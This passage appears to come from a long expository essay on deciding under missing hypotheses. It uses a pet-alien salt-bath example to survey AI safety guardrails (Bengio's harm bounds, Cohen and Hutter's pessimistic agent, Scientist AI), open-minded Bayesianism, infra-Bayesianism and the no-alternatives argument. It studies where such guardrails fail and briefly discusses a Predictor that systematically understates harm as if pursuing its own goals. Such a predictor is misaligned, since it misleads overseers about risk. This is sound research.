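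*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique of the bound, objects mainly to this dependence. If the true theory has no prior weight, not even a weaker version of the bound holds. Checking that the set contains the truth would also mean checking that the system's model of the world is good enough to foresee harm, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. A false hypothesis in the set could still predict the harm and stop the plan, as with the veto condition, but the theorem does not guarantee that one will.

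A method that drops the true hypothesis in only 10 percent of cases can still lead to harm in more than 10 percent of the cases where someone acts. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) applies the same logic to diagrams of cause and effect: act only if every diagram still under consideration predicts a benefit. The paper proves a limit on the probability of both acting and doing harm, with the caveat that this does not limit the probability of harm once one has acted. Suppose 100 carers use a method that drops the true hypothesis in 10 cases. Those 10 carers go ahead and kill their aliens, while the other 90 see the warning and leave out the salt, so every salt bath that anyone runs is fatal.

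### The exploding bandit

Bengio and his co-authors tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's reward is the number of these features it has, plus random noise. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. If a reward is above a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

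They ran 10,000 episodes with several *guardrails*, which are checks that forbid any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. One guardrail averaged the risk over all the hypotheses. Another used the highest risk in the set defined by α. For comparison, a third used the true hypothesis, which would be unknown in practice.

The worst-case guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The averaging guardrail had no deaths when the limit was low, which fits the earlier point that averaging is less dangerous when a reward cannot offset a risk.

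The limit mattered even for the guardrail with access to the truth, because an agent that takes a 10 percent risk of death at each of 25 steps has about a 93 percent chance of dying.

In a separate test without guardrails or explosions, the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true risk of one half, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

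Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so with δ = 0.1 the theorem's full guarantee requires α to be below about 0.0001, where the guardrail is extremely conservative. The experiment always included the true list among the hypotheses, so it tests ways to handle outvoting but provides no evidence about missing hypotheses.

### The pessimistic agent

To limit excessive caution, Bengio and his co-authors suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It selects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

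With β = 0.9, the carer would include only the three hypotheses that favour salt, which together cover 95 percent, and would run the bath with salt. With β = 0.96, the carer would also include the fatal hypothesis and would leave out the salt.

An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so it sometimes defers to the mentor, letting the mentor act instead. At each step it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers if this estimate beats its own worst case by more than a randomly chosen margin, or if its own worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero.

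Their safety theorem uses a hypothesis about harm. For any event that has never happened, such as a salt bath, the hypothesis describes a world exactly like the true one, except that all rewards are zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the truth, so evidence cannot change the odds between the two. If β is high enough to include the hypothesis, the agent expects no reward after a salt bath and either does something else or asks the mentor.

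The pet-alien commenter wanted something close to this, a hypothesis that fits all the data and implies that the new idea is fatal. But the agent does not have to invent it when considering a plan, because its set of hypotheses already contains such a hypothesis for every event that is simple enough to compute.

Let *w* be the prior probability of the true model, and let *c* be the prior probability of the harm hypothesis divided by *w*. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least:

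1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*)

If *w* is 5 percent and *c* is one-sixteenth, then β must be about 0.9997 to make this 90 percent. Letting the mentor act for a long time first could make the true model much more probable. If that raised *w* to 90 percent, a β of about 0.994 would be enough.

The theorem covers harms that nobody knows how to describe, but it applies equally to good events that have never happened. Cohen and Hutter say that the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty, and they cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. But their agent isn't limited to copying the mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin, and heads earns twice as much. Both actions have precedents, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

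The theorem offers no protection against a second salt bath if the mentor gives the first. It also assumes that the true world is in the set. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption very weak by including every computable world, but then they have no practical way to calculate the agent's choices. They hope that workable approximations will keep some of the benefits.

### Working with partial theories

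A complete theory of the world is too large to use, and any approximation has to deal with that. Bengio and his co-authors list as an open problem finding bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds could also avoid the need to give weight to a single theory that is right about everything. The carer could then consider "salt draws water out of the alien's body" without attaching it to a theory of the alien's moods.

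Another difficulty is that training a neural network usually produces one model rather than a ranked list of alternatives. In an online discussion of a similar design, one participant doubted that training several networks would help much, because networks trained the same way tend to behave alike. Another thought that training from different random settings might produce networks close to the most probable models. If all the networks fail to predict the same harm, relying on the most cautious one will not reveal it.

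Bengio has since made this kind of guardrail part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes its Bayesian approach. Because committing to a single explanation of the evidence can make the system confidently wrong, it keeps several competing ones and favours the simpler ones.

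*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed version. Its system assigns probabilities to individual statements in ordinary language. The Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them. The guardrail then compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large.

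For the carer, this would work well against outvoting. If the probability of death is 5 percent with salt and 0.1 percent without, salt makes the odds of death about 53 times as high. A strict guardrail would block the salt bath no matter how much the alien might enjoy it.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, a Predictor that systematically understates harm as if it had goals of its own. Under assumptions about training, training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor, because it would have to make coordinated errors across many questions and would not be rewarded for doing so. The theorem measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would believe given the available data, and it doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the Explainer never proposes that salt might be poisonous, and the Predictor honestly puts the risk at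 0.1 percent with or without salt, the guardrail will let the carer run the bath.

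## The view that an agent should not depend on finding the hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent starts with a hypothesis for every computable event, which no real agent can do. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have looked for ways to act sensibly with a short list of hypotheses that may not include the truth. They have tried reserving probability for whatever is not on the list, learning from past surprises, and using hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

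### Something else

In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017), the statistician George Barnard complained that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that anyone can complete the list by adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something else". His example was the melting point of the element californium. Californium might not have one, because it might turn straight into vapour or soften like glass. An experimenter can calculate probabilities for the melting point assuming it exists, and set aside a small probability for everything else.

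Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Bayes' rule requires that number, but nobody knows it. Suppose a reasoner gives a 90 percent probability to a fair coin and 10 percent to the catch-all, then sees ten heads in a row. If ten heads are certain under the catch-all, its probability rises to about 99 percent. If they are as likely as under a fair coin, its probability stays at 10 percent, and if they are far less likely, it drops to almost nothing. The reasoner has no grounds for choosing among these answers.

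Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, was untroubled. He held that a posterior only compares the hypotheses people have suggested so far, and that if someone has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, "of course we bring it in." Barnard answered that a probability of one third on one list of hypotheses need not mean the same as one third on another list. Lindley said he would bet at two to one on either. Barnard replied that you can do that only if you know the list is complete, and you don't. A scientist reporting results can simply state which hypotheses they compared, but someone about to act on the results is making the kind of bet that Barnard said requires a complete list.

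The philosopher Abner Shimony included the catch-all in an account of scientific reasoning that he called tempered personalism. The reasoner considers the hypotheses that people have seriously proposed, and gives each enough initial probability that good evidence could make it the most probable. The catch-all covers the rest. Shimony suggested giving it no numerical probability, which avoids inventing a number but leaves the reasoner unable to say how likely the listed hypotheses are overall. In a later reply to his critic Paul Teller, Shimony reports the objection that he had not fully explained "seriously proposed", leaving it unclear how restrictive the condition was. Anyone who wants to heed plausible warnings and ignore silly ones has the same difficulty.

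### The food inspector

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) turned the idea into a formal theory called *open-minded Bayesianism*. In its example, a food inspector tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20 percent if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. It then occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

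An ordinary Bayesian who had left this hypothesis out would have given it zero probability forever. The open-minded inspector takes some probability from the catch-all and gives it to the new hypothesis. The old hypotheses keep the same odds relative to each other.

Suppose, using invented priors, that the inspector thinks in hindsight that contaminated strips deserved a prior of 1 percent, with the other 99 percent split evenly between the careful and the careless kitchen. The five positive tests had a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful, about one in 3,000 if it is careless, and one if the strips are contaminated. Contamination therefore has a posterior of about 98 percent. The evidence she already had strongly supports a hypothesis she has only just thought of, and it should.

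Wenmackers and Romeijn describe several versions of the theory. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and predictions are symbols without values that appear in every later calculation. In the "silent" version, the reasoner states probabilities only on the assumption that one of the current hypotheses is true. In a hybrid version, the reasoner follows the silent version while evidence comes in and uses the catch-all only when someone proposes a new hypothesis.

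### A stream of false ideas

A reasoner who accepts new hypotheses can be misled by bad ones. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether an open-minded Bayesian still converges to the truth once the true hypothesis is on the list. An ordinary Bayesian does, and so does an open-minded one if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. If they never stop, convergence can fail in every version of open-minded Bayesianism that Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed.

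In the silent version, for example, suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and the reasoner already has that hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis on which the next flip is certain to be tails, and the reasoner gives it a probability of 20 percent. The rules allow this. The reasoner's probability for tails will then be at least 20 percent infinitely often, although the true probability is 10 percent.

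In the hybrid version, all new hypotheses draw their priors from the catch-all's fixed share, so later ones get less and less. This limit does not solve the problem, because someone can design a new hypothesis after seeing the data so that it fits them perfectly. After 20 flips, the hypothesis of a fair coin has given the actual sequence a probability of about one in a million, while a hypothesis made to fit gives it a probability of one. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis immediately becomes about as probable as the true one, and it can then make a badly biased prediction about flip 21. If each new hypothesis receives half of the remaining share, the wait between them only has to grow by about one flip each time for this to keep happening forever.

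The philosopher John Earman worried that later theories would get too little probability from a shrinking reserve to compete. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the danger is instead that later theories get too much.

Sterkenburg and de Heide treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the reasoner did. Its posterior on arrival then equals its prior, and only new data can raise it. Combined with a fixed reserve, this restores convergence. Once someone formulates the true hypothesis, the reasoner's probabilities for the next observation approach the true ones with probability one. Sterkenburg and de Heide could not prove the same for predictions about the whole future, though they expect it to hold.

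A drawback of the repair is that the food inspector starts by giving contaminated strips a probability of only 1 percent, despite the five positive tests. Each further positive test multiplies the odds of contaminated strips relative to a careless kitchen by five, so she has to order three more dishes before she thinks contamination more likely than not. Wenmackers and Romeijn thought it reasonable for her to stop ordering at once.

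Both papers assume that new hypotheses come from outside the theory. Sterkenburg and de Heide explicitly set aside how anyone conceives of new hypotheses and when a reasoner should start looking for them. Their guarantee begins only when the true hypothesis is added, which may be too late if the reasoner's next action is irreversible.

### When awareness grows

Economists call not having thought of a possibility *unawareness*, and they have asked how a person's choices should change once the person becomes aware of it. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*. When a person learns that some possibilities are false, Bayes' rule removes them and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Reverse Bayesianism also keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities when a person adds new ones. If rain was twice as likely as snow before someone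 thought of hail, it should still be twice as likely afterwards. Open-minded Bayesianism treats its old hypotheses the same way.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones, because it may explain evidence that had seemed to favour one of them. They accept the rule under its supporters' assumptions, but deny that rationality requires it in general.

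Before the food inspector thinks of the possibility that her test strips are contaminated, her odds are 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless. Once she is 98 percent sure that the strips are contaminated, the test results are almost no evidence about the kitchen, so her odds should return to nearly even. Under reverse Bayesianism, they would stay at 3.2 million to one. A defender can reply that the old hypothesis was really "the kitchen is careless and the strips work", and that its odds against "the kitchen is careful and the strips work" have not changed. But the inspector had never thought about whether the strips worked. Steele and Stefánsson argue that in such cases what a person believed before can't be clearly separated from what is new, so there is no general way to say which odds to keep.

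The rule also leaves the most important number open, because it does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

Simon Grant and John Quiggin ask instead what people should do before they discover the missing possibility. They argue that people who remember having overlooked things before have good inductive reason to expect more surprises, even if they cannot describe what they have overlooked this time. This supports a precautionary rule of thumb that favours options with well-understood consequences over those that seem prone to unpleasant surprises.

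This has an advantage over a bare catch-all, because a history of surprises can differ between kinds of action. Someone who has had a hundred uneventful train journeys and several disasters with home wiring has reason to be more wary of the next wiring job than of the next train, even with no idea what they have overlooked about the wiring.

### Knowing half the bits

An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability to every possible observation. In Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, such as all those that put the probability of rain between 30 and 45 percent. It may also leave some matters entirely open. The set must be closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members, and is called a *credal set*. Such sets come from an older field called *imprecise probability*.

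The agent still has a prior over its hypotheses. To evaluate a plan under any one of them, it uses the worst case:

value of a plan under hypothesis h = the lowest expected utility of the plan over all distributions in h

Kosoy explained the idea to Daniel Filan on his AI safety podcast, AXRP, using the example of an infinite sequence of bits. Suppose an agent's hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit is 0. Its set contains every probability distribution in which the odd-numbered bits are certain to be 0, whatever the even-numbered bits are. The even-numbered bits might all be 1, or follow a pattern that no computer could produce.

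Suppose the agent can bet on each bit before seeing it. A correct guess wins 90 cents and a wrong one loses a dollar. On odd-numbered bits, the agent bets on 0 and wins every time. On even-numbered bits, either bet loses a dollar in the worst case, and guessing at random loses 5 cents on average. Not betting loses nothing, so the agent doesn't bet. After 100 bits it has won $45, no matter what the even-numbered bits were.

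A Bayesian has to give the even-numbered bits definite probabilities. If it thinks the next even-numbered bit is 60 percent likely to be 1, it expects to gain 14 cents by betting on 1. If its probabilities are right, it will do better than the infra-Bayesian agent. But suppose an opponent who can predict the Bayesian's bets chooses the even-numbered bits, and always picks the value it bets against. If the Bayesian bets every time, it loses $50 on those bits and ends up $5 down overall. Learning from experience does not help, because the opponent also predicts what it has learned.

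Filan asked why an ordinary Bayesian could not average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that an average is a single distribution, so it again makes definite predictions about the bits that were supposed to stay open. A Bayesian agent can also only use distributions it can compute, so it becomes certain that the whole world is simple enough to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent can assume this about some parts of the world and leave the others open.

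Updating is harder than in the ordinary theory. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to choose at the start. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching a number to each distribution. When an observation rules out some course of events, the agent adds the value it would have expected in that case to the number, so its later choices still fit its original plan.

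### What the agent must still get right

Infra-Bayesianism still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which the real world has to lie inside at least one of the agent's sets. If it does, Kosoy told Filan, the agent will learn this and make use of it. The agent in the example doesn't need a true account of the even-numbered bits, but if any odd-numbered bit is 1, its hypothesis is false and the guarantee of $45 no longer holds.

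Recent work gives the promise of learning a more exact form. In a *robust bandit*, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions. A hypothesis assigns each action a set of possible distributions over outcomes. One hypothesis is true, but the learner does not know which, and in every round an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. Let V be the best reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against this adversary. The learner's *regret* over T rounds is then:

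regret = T × V − (the learner's expected total reward)

This is a modest standard, since it compares the learner with someone who also does not know what the adversary will do. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a learner for one class of these problems whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. If the regret is around 100 after 10,000 rounds, it will be around 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Earlier work had shown that such learning was possible, but not that a computer could do it in a reasonable time. In this class of problems, rewards are linear, and the actions and outcomes form balls in ordinary geometric space. The true hypothesis must fix certain linear relations between an action and its average outcome.

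The learner doesn't have to discover the whole hypothesis. If the adversary never uses some of the freedom that the hypothesis allows, the learner may never find out about that freedom, but it loses nothing as a result. However, small changes to the problem make it intractable. Kosoy and Pathak prove that it becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a many-dimensional triangle) instead of a ball, so there is almost certainly no fast general method. Finding the best action is then hard even when the true hypothesis is known. They also give an example in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

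*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) covers a much wider range of problems, including some in which actions change the situation the agent faces next, but does not address computing time. In one of its examples, each hypothesis specifies one recommended action for each situation and constrains only what follows from that action, so anything may follow from the other actions.

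### A bandit with a trap

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. One of their tests is much like the salt bath. A gambling machine has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 70 percent and the other with probability 30 percent, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 70 percent arm also sometimes gives −1,000, which never happens in a safe world.

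The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but none for whether the world is risky, and it judges actions by their worst case. The results below are for agents that always take the action that looks best to them.

| Worlds in the test | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
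| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, without needing to know that prior. In the safe worlds its regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull on average, so an agent would have a regret of 39.6 after choosing the worse arm 99 times.

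This is good evidence that worst-case reasoning protects an agent from a bad prior, but the agent already had the risky world among its hypotheses. Like the exploding bandit, the test is therefore about other hypotheses outvoting the risky one. It does not show how the agent would fare if nobody had told it that an arm could be a trap.

In another test, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent only a range for each arm's probability of reward, 30 to 70 percent for the first arm and 40 to 80 percent for the second. The exact values may change at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 40 percent chance of reward, even if the first arm keeps producing more rewards, because an adversary could be making that arm look attractive. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, given what the agent knows, and acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the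 ranges would choose the same arm.

### Back to the salt bath

Suppose the carer's only definite hypothesis is that the alien likes salt, and the carer reserves 10 percent probability for "something else". Under the definite hypothesis, the salt bath is worth 10 units and the ordinary bath 3, but neither has a known value under the catch-all. If something unknown is equally bad for the alien in both baths, it doesn't affect the choice, and the carer runs the salt bath however large the reserve is. The reserve protects the alien only if the carer already suspects that salt is worse than fresh water. With a reserve of 10 percent, the carer would have to expect the salt bath to be more than 63 units worse under the catch-all before choosing the ordinary bath.

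Suppose a friend now suggests that salt might be fatal, and the carer moves half of the reserve to this hypothesis. Its probability among the listed hypotheses is then 5/95, or about 5.3 percent, which is below the 6.4 percent needed to stop the bath. Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair makes no difference, because the new hypothesis gives all the fresh-water baths the same probabilities as the old one does. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help either, because it leaves the probability of the new hypothesis up to the carer.

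Grant and Quiggin's advice leads to a better choice. Suppose 4 of the last 40 new treats went wrong in ways the carer had not foreseen, while none of 500 ordinary baths did. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a bad surprise is 5/42, or about 12 percent, for the salt bath and 0.2 percent for the ordinary one. If a surprise means death, the salt bath is worth about −3 and the ordinary bath about 2.8, so the carer leaves out the salt without having thought of poison.

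But a carer who relies on their own experience is likely to underestimate the danger. The alien is still alive, so the four treats that went wrong may have caused nothing worse than a rash. If the carer values a rash at −10 and expects nothing worse from the salt bath, the bath is worth about 7.6 and the carer goes ahead. To judge the danger better, the carer would need to know what happened to other people's aliens.

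An infra-Bayesian carer can have a hypothesis that describes how the alien reacts to fresh water and leaves its reaction to salt completely open. Under that hypothesis, the worst case of a salt bath is death, at −100, and the ordinary bath is still worth 3. If this is the carer's only hypothesis, the alien is safe. But if the carer gives this hypothesis a probability of 5 percent and gives 95 percent to "the alien likes salt", the salt bath is again worth 4.5, and the carer runs it, just as it can when the 5 percent hypothesis is a specific warning about salt.

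The carer could refuse to put probabilities on the two hypotheses and judge each action by whichever hypothesis gives the worse result, as the agent did in the trap experiment. That rules out the salt, but it also gives the carer no reason to ask the alien about it. If the carer asks, the worst case is that the alien says salt is fatal and gets its ordinary bath, which is worth 3, the same as not asking. If asking has even a slight downside, the carer will never find out whether the alien would have loved salt. The averaging carer would have asked before using the salt, even though it was willing to risk the alien's life.

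Kosoy and Pathak's learner would be a dangerous carer for a different reason. It is cautious about what the adversary might do under each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so it tries actions that might turn out well to learn about them. Its guarantee limits the total loss over many rounds, on the assumption that every round offers the same choices. That assumption fails if the learner kills the alien, because it can't bathe the alien in later rounds.

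Even a cautious infra-Bayesian carer has to recognize that what it knows about fresh water does not cover a salt bath. If it assumes that salt makes no difference, the hypothesis that the alien enjoys any bath between 20 and 30 degrees also covers a salt bath at 25 degrees, and the alien is content even in the worst case the carer considers.

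## What a search for harmful hypotheses can show

To see that experience with fresh water does not cover a salt bath, the carer has to imagine some way salt could matter. The pet-alien comment recommended searching for such dangers by deliberately trying to think how the bath could kill the alien. How much the carer should change its mind after finding a possible danger, or finding none, depends on how good the search is, which the carer can partly measure.

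### Murphyjitsu

Multicore and Styrke, in *Murphyjitsu*, give the planning exercise in four steps, which they take from a blogger called alkjash:

1. Make a plan.
2. Imagine that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed.
3. If that would shock you, stop.
4. Otherwise, picture the likeliest way for the plan to fail, guard against it, and repeat.

Step 3 relies on how surprised you would feel at a particular outcome. Arnold, in *Inner Simulator / Surprise-o-meter*, describes checking this feeling as a technique of its own. It is a good way to bring out knowledge that someone has but isn't using. A carer who knows that salt might be fatal to the alien, but is choosing its evening bath from a list of treats, may well remember the danger when they picture the alien dead in the tub.

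The stopping rule works less well when a hypothesis is missing. A carer who has never thought of salt as a poison would be shocked to find the alien dead, but so would a carer with good evidence that salt is harmless. Both would stop at step 3 the first time.

Shock is also a rough measure of risk. With the utilities used so far, the carer should leave out the salt if it has more than a 6.4 percent chance of killing the alien. That is about the chance of four heads in a row, which would shock nobody, so the rule is strict enough here. But if the alien's death counted as −10,000 instead of −100, the limit would be about 0.07 percent, or between ten and eleven heads in a row. Most people would be shocked by a much shorter run, so they would stop searching while the risk was still too high.

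The pet-alien comment sets a stricter test than murphyjitsu. Any likely cause of failure counts in murphyjitsu, including a leaking tub, but in the alien case the imagined cause must also be compatible with "most/all of the data" the carer has seen. This rules out "water kills the alien", since the alien has survived many baths. The word "most" is sensible because an observation can be mistaken. Suppose salt harms the alien, but the carer once mistook sugar for salt and saw the alien eat it safely. A carer who insisted on fitting every observation would reject the true hypothesis.

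### When nobody can find an alternative

The comment treats failure to find a harm hypothesis mainly as a sign of how clever the carer is, but it could also be evidence about whether the bath is harmful. Philosophers of science have studied a similar inference in physics. Researchers have defended string theory for decades without being able to test it directly, partly because nobody has found another theory that does the same job.

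Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether such a failure supports the claim that the existing theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. That is enough for the carer, who only needs to know what will happen in the bath. They count something as an alternative only if it satisfies the same theoretical constraints, fits the same data, and makes different predictions about some future experiments. A theory that differs only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter, is not a separate alternative. "Salt kills the alien" is an alternative to "the alien likes salt", because both fit the fresh-water baths and they disagree about the salt bath.

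Physicists' failure to find a rival to string theory can support the theory only indirectly, because the theory does not predict that failure. The support depends on how many alternatives exist, whether or not anyone knows them. If there are few, a search is more likely to find none, and the theory scientists already have is more likely to be right. Finding none therefore raises the probability that the theory is right.

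Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or four. If it has none, it is certainly right, and if it has four, it has a one-in-five chance of being right, so its initial probability is 60 percent. If there are four alternatives, a search has a 60 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Finding none raises the theory's probability to 77 percent.

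For two possible numbers of alternatives, *i* and *k*, the core of the proof is one equation:

P(right and none found) − P(right) × P(none found) = yᵢ × yₖ × (tᵢ − tₖ) × (fᵢ − fₖ)

Here *y* is the probability that there are a given number of alternatives, *t* is the probability that the theory is right given that number, and *f* is the probability that the search finds no alternatives. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.12. Because this product is positive, finding no alternatives supports the theory. The full proof adds up terms like this for every pair of numbers.

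The theorem needs only weak assumptions. Extra alternatives must never make the theory more likely to be right or the search more likely to find nothing, and at least one increase in the number of alternatives must lower both probabilities. If we knew how many alternatives there were, an empty search must not change the probability that the theory is right. There may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are.

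But the search may have failed because the problem was too hard for the searchers. Dawid and colleagues include this possibility in their model, and it can account for most of the failure. If the problem in the example has an even chance of being so hard that no search would find an alternative, an empty search raises the theory's probability from 60 percent to only 67 percent. It raises the probability that the problem is too hard by a larger proportion, from 50 to 59 percent.

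The model assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. Herzberg (2014) pointed out this assumption in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* and proved a more general version of the theorem.

### Is the support large enough to act on?

The theorem shows that an empty search gives some support, but it doesn't establish how much. Menon (2018) objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the support may be negligible, and that it is large only if someone adjusts the initial probabilities implausibly. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the required probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field.

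A field's record matters because if similar theories in the field have kept making correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and so there may be few alternatives to the new theory. Dawid and colleagues call this the meta-inductive argument. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) accepts that the absence of alternatives cannot be shown to give significant support by itself, but argues that it can when combined with such a record. The carer's equivalent would be a record of what happened when the alien got earlier treats that had survived a search.

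In *Assessing Scientific Theories*, Dardashti and Hartmann argue that even weak support matters because it can be a reason to keep working on a theory. They distinguish supporting a theory from accepting it. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1 to 5 percent supports it, but nobody should accept the theory at 5 percent. This is a good defence of research on string theory, but it doesn't help the carer, who has to decide whether to run the bath. Dardashti and Hartmann also require that the searchers have really explored the alternatives. That condition applies to the carer as well as to string theorists, and ten minutes of idle thought before the bath would not meet it.

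A more basic objection comes from van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*. He denies that a theory must become more probable when it has fewer alternatives, since scientists do not choose theories at random. His counterexample has ten hypotheses with a probability of 10 percent each, five of which imply some background claim. When evidence rules out one of those five, the probability of the background claim falls from 50 to 44 percent. He argues that this drop should count against the other four, leaving each at 9.9 percent, slightly less probable than before despite having one fewer alternative.

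The counterexample seems to count the same evidence twice. The background claim became less probable only because the first hypothesis dropped out, and updating by Bayes' rule already accounts for that when it raises each of the other nine to 11.1 percent. But van Basshuysen is right that we learn little from the number of alternatives unless we know which ones they are, since a carer should worry more about one plausible poison than about a dozen far-fetched ones.

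*When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) applies the same mathematics to reasons instead of theories, and one of its examples resembles the salt bath. Someone sees no good reason to think that leaving a fan on overnight is dangerous, so they leave it on. If a real danger would probably have left reasons for the person to find, finding none makes danger less likely. Menon rejects the analogy with the original argument. Eva and Hartmann warn that the person must usually look for reasons on the other side too, because finding no reason to think the fan is safe would count against its safety in the same way.

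### How many searches are enough?

The carer can avoid counting alternatives by asking directly whether any true harm hypothesis is missing from the list. Let *h* be the probability that one is, before the search. Let *d* be the search's *detection power*, the probability that it finds the true harm hypothesis if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, then by Bayes' rule:

P(harm | nothing found) = h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

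Suppose the carer starts with a 20 percent probability that the salt bath is fatal for some reason not on the list. The table shows how much of that probability remains after searches that find nothing.

| Search | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One search with 60% detection power | 9.1% |
| Two independent searches with 60% power | 3.8% |
| The same two searches, with identical blind spots | 9.1% |
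| Two independent searches with 10% power | 16.8% |

The carer should not run the bath after a single search with 60 percent power, because the remaining risk of 9.1 percent is above the 6.4 percent limit. A second search brings the risk below the limit if it is independent of the first, but not if it misses the same harms. One search with 73 percent power would be enough, but the carer would need 13 independent searches with 10 percent power.

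Some dangers may be beyond any search the carer can arrange, because nobody available has the concepts to describe them. If these dangers make up half of the original 20 percent risk, the remaining risk never drops below 11.1 percent, however many searches find nothing. In this example, if they make up more than about 27 percent of the original risk, no amount of searching can justify the salt bath.

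The starting probability also matters, and it depends on how the carer chose the plan. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, one picked from the top 20 had a 50 percent chance of having a hidden harm, and the highest-scoring plan had a 99 percent chance. With the same 6.4 percent limit and 60 percent detection power, the carer would need three independent searches that find no harm for the plan picked from the top 20, and eight for the highest-scoring plan.

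Applying Eva and Hartmann's warning also changes the result. Suppose the carer also looks for evidence that salt is safe, and would have a 30 percent chance of finding it if salt were harmless and no chance if it were fatal. If both searches find nothing, the probability of harm is 12.5 percent instead of 9.1 percent.

### A danger for every plan

We have assumed so far that a search finds a danger only when there is one. In practice, anyone can invent a harm hypothesis that fits all the evidence. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how in the 1950s with the made-up colour word "grue". Choose some future date. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before that date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two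 disagree about emeralds first examined after that date.

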